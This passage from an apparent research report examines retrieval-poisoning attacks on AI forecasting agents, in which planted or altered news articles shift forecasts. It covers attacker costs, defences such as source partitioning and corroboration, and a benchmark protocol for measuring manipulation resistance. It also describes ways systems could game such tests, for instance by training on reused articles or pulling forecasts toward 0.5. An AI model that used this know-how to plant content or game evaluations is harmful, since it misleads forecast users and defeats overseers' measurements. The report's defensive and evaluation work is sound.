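To split an archive, an operator has to control which passages each run can search, as a company with its own news index can. A system that uses a commercial web search can apply only the other defence, screening, because its agents all query the same index and can all retrieve the same planted page. Both of the multi-agent systems that Zhang and Stadie copied search the web, and neither published design describes a defence against planted articles.

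A forecasting system could imitate partitioning by assigning each website to one agent and hiding that site's pages from the others. With eight agents, each would have to discard about seven eighths of its search results. Zhang and Stadie mention isolating sources in this way but did not test it. An attacker would need at least five websites to control the median, and about seven on average if the assignment were random and secret. Seven would cost about $85 at $12 per domain, or about $4,200 at $600 per regional news site. Isolation would therefore deter far more attackers if combined with a verified allow-list.

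Taking the median of the agents' forecasts instead of the mean requires no control of the index. With ten agents, the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted agents' forecasts until five agents are corrupted. This could help on stock questions, where probably only some agents find the article, but much less on political questions, where most agents seem to find it.

### Requiring independent corroboration

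Both studies propose that a forecaster should give little weight to an event until several independent sources report it. Lu and Zhang include this rule in an audit layer, which would also report more uncertainty when sources disagree and compare forecasts with market prices. Zhang and Stadie suggest grouping near-identical articles and counting each group as one source. Neither study tested the rule.

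A rule that required *n* sources would set a minimum number of planted articles, because fewer than *n* would have almost no effect. It would also suit systems that search the web, since it works on whatever the search returns. The AIA copy's supervisor already detects some single-source events, and a rule that discounted them would reduce the shift in the forecast without extra model calls.

Deciding which sources are independent is difficult. The outlets that repeated the false Litecoin story all relied on one press release. Grouping similar texts would catch simple copies but miss articles that describe the same invented story in different words. In Chen and colleagues' tests, apparent agreement between different kinds of source misled Gemini 3 Flash more often than anything else did, so a rule that counted sources without tracing their origin could make a well-prepared attack more convincing.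 Three new domains cost only $36. To raise the price of an attack much further, the rule would have to require checks on who owns each site, how long it has existed and where its information came from.

Corroboration might work better against altered articles, which got past screening. If a genuine report gives one figure and the altered version another, a system that compares them can detect the conflict. It would still need a way to determine which version is right, and the attacker could publish more copies of the false one.

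The rule would also slow the response to real news, which often starts with one outlet. Take the earlier example of a forecast that should be 0.95 if a report is true and 0.15 if it is false. A rule that gave every single-source report a 20% chance of being true would produce

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.31

An invented report would then shift the forecast by 0.16 instead of 0.80 and would not move it past 0.5. A true report would also move it only to 0.31 until a second source appeared. That delay may matter little for a question due in a month, but for a one-day stock forecast, the news could be useless by the time anyone confirms it. How much the rule harms forecasts therefore depends on how much genuine news has only one source when the forecast is made, which neither study measured.

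## Reporting manipulation resistance beside accuracy in forecasting benchmarks

Forecasting benchmarks rank systems by accuracy, but a planted article can determine a system's forecasts and leave its average accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang and Stadie compared the basic forecaster's predictions with how share prices later moved. They had fixed in advance which way the attacker would push each forecast, and that direction was right on 96 of the 183 questions.

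| Questions | Direction correct, clean | Direction correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| Planted claim pointed the wrong way (87) | 50% | 15% |
| Planted claim pointed the right way (96) | 46% | 86% |

The overall change is within sampling error. ForecastBench questions about 37 shares showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the planted claim supported the wrong answer and rose from 59% to 88% when it supported the right one, while overall accuracy went from 55% to 56%.

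Simple arithmetic explains this. If the attacker is right on a share *h* of questions, and the forecaster ends up on the attacker's side in a share *f* of forecasts, then

accuracy = *h* × *f* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*)

On the 183 questions, the forecaster took the attacker's side about equally often whether the attacker was right (about 86% of the time) or wrong (85%). With *h* at 0.52, the formula gives an accuracy of 52%. If the attacker guesses at random, *h* is 0.5 and accuracy is 50%, no matter how often the forecaster takes the attacker's side.

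Zhang and Stadie conclude that accuracy is no longer a useful measure of harm under this attack, but that depends on the questions. Without the attack, their forecaster was right about short-term share prices 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so it had no accuracy to lose. If it had been right 70% of the time, the same attack would have cut its accuracy to about 50%. Even a drop that large would probably not show up on a leaderboard, because a real attacker would target only a few questions. If accuracy fell by 20 points on 2% of questions, the average would fall by 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error of about 3 points on 1,000 questions.

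In Lu and Zhang's tests, by contrast, five articles that argued for YES made the forecasters much less accurate, raising the basic Qwen forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451 and the strict one's from 0.184 to 0.432. Articles that argued for NO slightly improved both scores. Only 15% of the questions resolved YES, so an attacker pushing towards NO was right 85% of the time.

Splitting the Brier score into two parts shows how much of the change comes from the choice of direction:

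mean Brier score = (average forecast − share of questions resolving YES)² + variance of the errors

The basic forecaster's clean forecasts averaged 0.49, so the first part was (0.49 − 0.15)², or 0.116. The push towards YES raised the average to about 0.705 and the first part to 0.308. That increase of 0.192 accounts for nearly all of the measured increase of 0.201. Because the clean forecasts were too high on average, the push towards NO, which lowered the average to about 0.39, cut the first part by 0.057. This more than offset an increase of about 0.02 in the variance.

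Accuracy under attack depends heavily on whether the attacker pushes the forecast toward or away from the actual outcome. A benchmark therefore needs to measure how far the forecast moves, which doesn't depend on the outcome, and to report accuracy separately for the questions on which the attacker pushed in the wrong direction.

### What current benchmarks report

Recent papers on new forecasting benchmarks usually include a table that compares them with older ones. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compares eight benchmarks by how they control the evidence models read. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten on features such as dated replay and agent memory. The table in *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) shows whether each benchmark is reproducible and tests adaptation, and the one in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang,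 Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a column for calibration. None of the four tables has a column for planted content.

Authors choose such columns to show what is new in their own work, so a missing column is weak evidence. But Lu and Zhang also looked for earlier tests and found little. They mention an August 2026 survey of AI forecasting agents that has no section on adversarial robustness. The closest precedent they found in a benchmark paper was in FutureX, a live benchmark for agents that predict events. The FutureX team gave research agents the address of a fake news site in five scenarios, too few to support a score.

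### Why replayable benchmarks suit the test

Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench and FutureX use questions about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Entrants generally do their own searching, and the organisers don't control what they read. To compare a clean run with an attacked one, the organisers would have to change those search results or publish false news. They also can't repeat the test on a model released later because, as Ye and colleagues point out, nobody can recreate the past forecasting situation for it.

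ForecastBench could still run a limited manipulation test. Dominus describes how the benchmark's organisers run their own baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. They could add a forced-context test by running the models a third time with a planted article in the prompt. No one outside the benchmark would see the article, but the test would cover only the models that the organisers run themselves.

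Replayable benchmarks use questions that have already resolved and give the model only information that was available on a past date. The organisers hold the archive, so they can run the system with and without an added article.

| Benchmark | Questions for testing | Stored material | Who searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastGym | 150 | 131,000 results from four commercial search services | Nobody, because the model reads saved results |
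| FutureSim | 330 | 7.4 million news articles | The agent |
| Forecast-Dojo | 230 | 18.8 million news articles | The agent |
| FABench | 287 | 20.1 million news pages, plus screened web search | The agent |

ForecastGym suits forced-context tests because its saved lists preserve the order in which real search services ranked pages, but an agent can't make its own searches. The other three benchmarks allow own-retrieval tests. FABench, which Wang, Wang and Deng introduce, has an archive search that returns the same results for the same query every time. This removes one source of noise, though a tester would have to switch off the benchmark's live web search. Wang and colleagues also ran ChatGPT and Claude models with FABench's tools in place of their built-in search, so the method works for closed models, but not for a commercial forecasting service that will use only its own search.

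FutureSim and most Forecast-Dojo questions have more than two possible outcomes. For these questions, a tester can measure the shift as the change in the probability of the outcome the attacker promotes.

Searching today's web with a date filter can leak the outcomes of past forecasting questions. Tao and colleagues saved search results while questions were open and reran the same queries after 60 of the questions had settled. Even with date filters, the new results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% of questions on Serper, 60% on Tavily and 92% on Exa. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 using Exa's filtered results, compared with 0.224 using results saved before the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found pages that directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The causes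 included new text added to old pages and sidebars showing later headlines.

Leaked outcomes would spoil a manipulation test as well as an accuracy test. A forecaster that has read the final score of a match will probably dismiss a planted report of a pre-match injury, and so look more resistant than it is. Even an offline archive can leak outcomes if its articles are misdated. Forecast-Dojo dates articles by the publication or modification date on the page and uses the crawl time only when those are missing, although Lu and Zhang found such dates unreliable in a similar archive. Dating articles by crawl time, as they did, would be safer.

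Benchmarks should report the search system as well as the model alongside each resistance score. In Tao and colleagues' test, changing the search service altered Gemini's final Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models given the same search results differed by 0.027. Most of the 0.043 difference came from one weak service. Still, only one in five of the web addresses collected came from more than one of the four services, so a planted page could easily appear in one service's results and not in another's.

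### A protocol for measuring resistance

The protocol proposed here needs about 200 resolved questions on events after the models' training data ends. Each question's market price on the forecast date should be between 0.10 and 0.90, the range Tao and colleagues use, because forecasts on near-certain questions have little room to move in one direction. Live question sets contain many near-certain questions. According to Dominus, half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

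For each question, the organisers write one set of articles that argues for YES and another that argues for NO. Exactly one set opposes each clean forecast, so all 200 questions count towards the reversal rate. The organisers can also measure accuracy under attack from the wrong side on every question, because one set always argues for the wrong outcome. Neither set depends on the clean forecast, so all systems face the same articles.

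| Run | What the forecaster can read | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, twice | The archive as it was | Accuracy and the noise floor |
| No search | The question only | How much the news helps |
| Genuine article, two runs | A real article it had not retrieved, first placed in its reading and then left for it to find | Placebo effect and response to real news |
| Forced context, both directions | One planted article at the top of the first search results | How far the forecaster follows it |
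| Own retrieval, both directions | 1, 4 or 16 planted articles in the archive | Exposure and the cost curve |

The budgets of 1, 4 and 16 articles come from Zhang and Stadie's defence tests, in which the strongest combination of defences withstood four articles but not sixteen. Half the questions should get invented articles and the other half altered genuine ones, since a defence that stops one kind can miss the other. The four- and sixteen-article sets should cover the story from different angles, because paraphrases tend to appear or disappear together in search results. The organisers should state which publisher name each article carries.

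Repeating these 13 runs four times for each of the 200 questions would produce 10,400 forecasts. At the prices Zhang and Stadie paid, they would cost about $31 for a single-search system and $2,700 for the AIA copy. Paying people to check the articles would cost more. With sixteen articles in each direction per question, there would be 6,400 to read, which would take about 213 hours at two minutes each. Using sixteen articles in each direction on only 50 questions, and four in each direction on the rest, would reduce the reading time to about 93 hours.

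Two hundred questions should be enough for most comparisons users care about. Zhang and Stadie's reversal rates on prediction-market questions had a margin of error of about 6 points, with about 206 opposing forecasts per model. Measuring an average shift takes fewer questions. Lu and Zhang's margin was about 0.015 with 500 questions, which implies roughly 0.05 with 50, enough to distinguish a shift of 0.20 from none. Small effects are harder to measure. The sixteen-article test of the combined defences had a margin of error of about 12 points with 42 questions, and narrowing that to 5 points would take about 220.

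A benchmark could publish a useful manipulation resistance score before it has enough resolved forecasts to tell its best systems apart by accuracy. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that a benchmark needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a system that beats the market's Brier score by 0.02, and four times as many for an advantage of 0.01.

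Agents that keep notes between forecasts should also be tested for whether planted content still affects them after it is removed. Notes make forecasts steadier, but Tao and colleagues found that they can also carry a mistake forward. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, all four models lowered their forecasts of a rate rise as their notes focused on slowing inflation. Meanwhile, the market's estimate rose, and the bank raised rates. Goel and colleagues saw models treat their own earlier notes as established fact. A tester could plant an article on one forecast date, remove it before the next and count how many later forecasts stay shifted.

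Adding an official denial on the later date would make the test more realistic, since false news about a prominent company often draws one. The denial might not undo the shift, because Wang and colleagues found that the agents they tested repeatedly made the error of favouring unofficial reports over newer official statements.

### A sample scorecard

Lu and Zhang published clean accuracy and attack results for the same forecasters, so their figures can fill in part of such a scorecard. The forecasters in the bottom four rows ignore the news, so their shifts are zero by design and needed no measurement. AUC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher forecast to a random question that resolved YES than to a random one that resolved NO, so guessing scores 0.50.

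| Forecaster | Brier, clean | AUC, clean | Net shift towards YES, five articles | Brier, attacked towards YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Qwen | 0.250 | 0.72 | 0.179 | 0.451 |
| Strict Qwen | 0.184 | 0.74 | 0.221 | 0.432 |
| Hermes | 0.226 | 0.75 | 0.127 | 0.367 |
| Basic Qwen without search | 0.159 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.159 |
| Hermes without search | 0.192 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Always answers 0.15 | 0.127 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.127 |
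| Copies the market price | 0.074 | not reported | 0 | 0.074 |

A buyer who compared the three news-reading forecasters only on their clean Brier scores would choose the strict one, which is the easiest to shift with planted content.

A bigger problem, shown in the bottom rows, is that Brier score and shift alone can favour forecasters that give their users no new information. On those two measures, a forecaster that answers 0.15 to every question beats all three that read the news, and one that copies the market price beats everything else in the table. AUC shows that the constant forecaster doesn't distinguish between questions, but it barely penalises the two models without search.

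### Rewarding forecasters that use real news

Benchmarks should therefore report a resistance score alongside a measure of how well the forecaster uses genuine news. One option is to measure how much the forecaster's Brier score improves when it can search. Tao and colleagues report both figures for four current models on the same questions.

| Model | Brier without news | Brier with news | Improvement |
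|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.038 |

Unlike Lu and Zhang's small models, all four did better with news, although only the gains for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini were statistically significant. Gemini depended on the news most, doing worse without it than always answering 0.5 but almost matching the best of the four with it. Planted articles may harm the forecasts of a model like that most, but no one has tested whether models that gain more from news also shift more in response to planted articles.

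In FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the eight main models without tools. When it could search, it read less than one full page per question. Search raised its accuracy by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average gain of 3.4, and it still finished in the leading group. It might resist manipulation well in an own-retrieval test, where the model finds its own sources, only because it reads so little, though it also sees excerpts in the search results. A forced-context test, which puts the planted article in the prompt, would show whether it can resist an article it has read.

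Measuring how much news improves a forecast is slow because it requires knowing the outcomes. A faster check would compare the effect of planted articles with that of equally important real ones. Forecast-Dojo already favours forecast dates on which the market price moved sharply or many new articles appeared. A tester could take those dates, remove the articles that reported the decisive event and rerun the forecaster. The change in the forecast would measure the forecaster's response to important real news. A good forecaster would change its forecast a lot when those articles were removed, but only a little when articles about an invented event of similar importance were added.

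This also tests defences more fairly than a randomly chosen genuine article does, because such an article usually contains nothing decisive. Passage screening, for example, discards nearly half of fresh genuine articles, and the damage depends on whether it discards the decisive ones.

### Forecasters that copy the market

A forecaster that repeats the market price won't change its forecast when someone plants an article, unless the article also moves the market. Its resistance on those questions doesn't show how well it would resist on questions that have no market, where its user may most need a forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about accuracy in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A model that can find human forecasts of the same question may match human performance just by copying them.

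On ForecastBench's 100-point index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the organisers' baseline models have a median score of 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. In one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts are within half a percentage point of a market price, though Dominus stresses that this resemblance doesn't prove copying.

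The simplest way to prevent a forecaster from copying the market price is to withhold it. ForecastGym hides search results that show the price, and Forecast-Dojo leaves it out of the prompt. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so an exact copy of the market price always scores zero. A row with an Alpha Score of zero and a shift of zero would be easy to recognise as a copy.

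If a user's system always sees a market price, though, that price may help protect the forecast. A second set of runs with the price included would measure how much it helps. The protection can fail if the false story moves the market first, as the fake Walmart press release did with Litecoin.

### Training to the test

If a benchmark reused the same planted articles, developers could train their systems, intentionally or not, to recognise them. Lu and Zhang's machine-text filter would have scored perfectly on a leaderboard based on their original articles, although it missed most of the articles generated with other settings.

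The organisers therefore need to keep the articles secret, use several models to write them and replace them every round. A company that runs its own system on the benchmark's archive can record what its agents read, so each set of articles is secret only until it is first used. Each round also needs new questions, because the outcomes of old ones eventually enter training data. Wang and colleagues built FABench so that they can generate questions for any past date the archive covers. An earlier run for 1 March 2026 produced 532 questions, and the first release covers 1 July.

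A system could also learn to tell attacked runs from clean ones. If it kept its search results from a clean run, it could spot a new article in the next run. Each run should start without memory of the others, and the organisers could leave out a few randomly chosen genuine articles each time so that the archive always differs.

A developer could instead tell the model to expect false articles. This would probably lower the reversal rate, but the model would get the same instruction in the clean and genuine-article runs, where too much suspicion would show up as a weaker response to real news. Attacks therefore don't need to be as rare in the protocol as they are in practice, as long as the system can't tell which run it is in.

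Planting some articles that argue for the market's favourite and others that argue against it closes another loophole. If the articles always argued against the favourite, a forecaster could do well by ignoring any surprising report. Paleka and colleagues warn of a comparable trick in ordinary forecasting benchmarks. A forecaster that bets everything on one election result, and makes all its other forecasts fit that result, is more likely to finish first than one that reports honest probabilities.

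If a benchmark reported only one measure, developers could improve that score without improving the forecaster. Suppose a developer pulls every forecast halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.90 becomes 0.70 and 0.10 becomes 0.30. This halves every shift in probability but leaves the reversal rate unchanged, because each forecast stays on its original side of 0.5. It also worsens the expected Brier score of a forecaster whose probabilities were already accurate. Developers would find it much harder to improve all three measures without making the forecaster better.

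### One score or several

A benchmark could combine accuracy and resistance by estimating the Brier score a user would get if a share *π* of questions came under attack:

expected Brier score = (1 − *π*) × clean score + *π* × attacked score

For the strict Qwen forecaster attacked towards YES, this is 0.184 + 0.248*π*, and for Hermes it is 0.226 + 0.141*π*. The strict forecaster is better than Hermes only when *π* is below about 0.39. Someone who forecasts obscure questions for private use might reasonably assume a *π* near zero, while someone who publishes forecasts that traders follow might assume a much higher one for certain questions. The benchmark's publisher can't know which user is reading, and a single score would impose one assumption on both.

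The formula also has the same problem as accuracy under attack. An attack towards NO would have slightly improved the strict forecaster's score, so it would have counted as a benefit in the combined score.

Other fields already report accuracy and manipulation resistance separately. Xiang and colleagues, who developed RobustRAG, give its accuracy without an attack beside the accuracy it guarantees when one passage is corrupted. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test programs that grade written text. They check whether the grades agree with human ratings, fall when someone removes information from a text, and stay the same or fall when someone adds only padding or changes the style. Language models acting as judges agreed best with the human ratings but were easy to manipulate.

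The second test, with missing information, serves the same purpose as the genuine-news test for forecasters. A program that gave every text the same grade would pass the manipulation test perfectly, just as a forecaster that ignored the news would not shift its forecast, but the program would fail the second test.

Xu and colleagues count a program as passing a manipulation test if its grades don't rise by a statistically significant amount. That rule would be risky for forecasters, because small tests detect few significant effects, so almost any system would pass. A better rule would require the upper end of the 95% interval for the reversal rate to fall below a stated limit. With a 20% limit, a system could pass with up to 30 reversals in 200 opposing forecasts but only 4 in 42, which would give developers a reason to accept a larger test.

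Compared with separate columns, a pass mark is easier for buyers to understand at a glance, and it prevents a developer from making up for a serious weakness with a slightly better Brier score. But it is hard to decide where to set it. The same 20% limit would fail both of Zhang and Stadie's multi-agent copies by a wide margin on political questions, where a single article in the archive reversed 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts. Most developers might then ignore the mark, and the easiest way to meet it would be to have the forecaster read less, since one that never searched would pass.

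For now, a public leaderboard is better off with separate columns for the clean Brier score, the improvement from news, the net shift and reversal rate at each budget, and the forced-context result. A buyer can still set a pass mark for a particular use, such as forecasts that trigger trades automatically, if the buyer also requires a minimum response to genuine news. The pass mark should apply to each type of question separately, because an average over sports and politics could hide that a system reverses most of its political forecasts.
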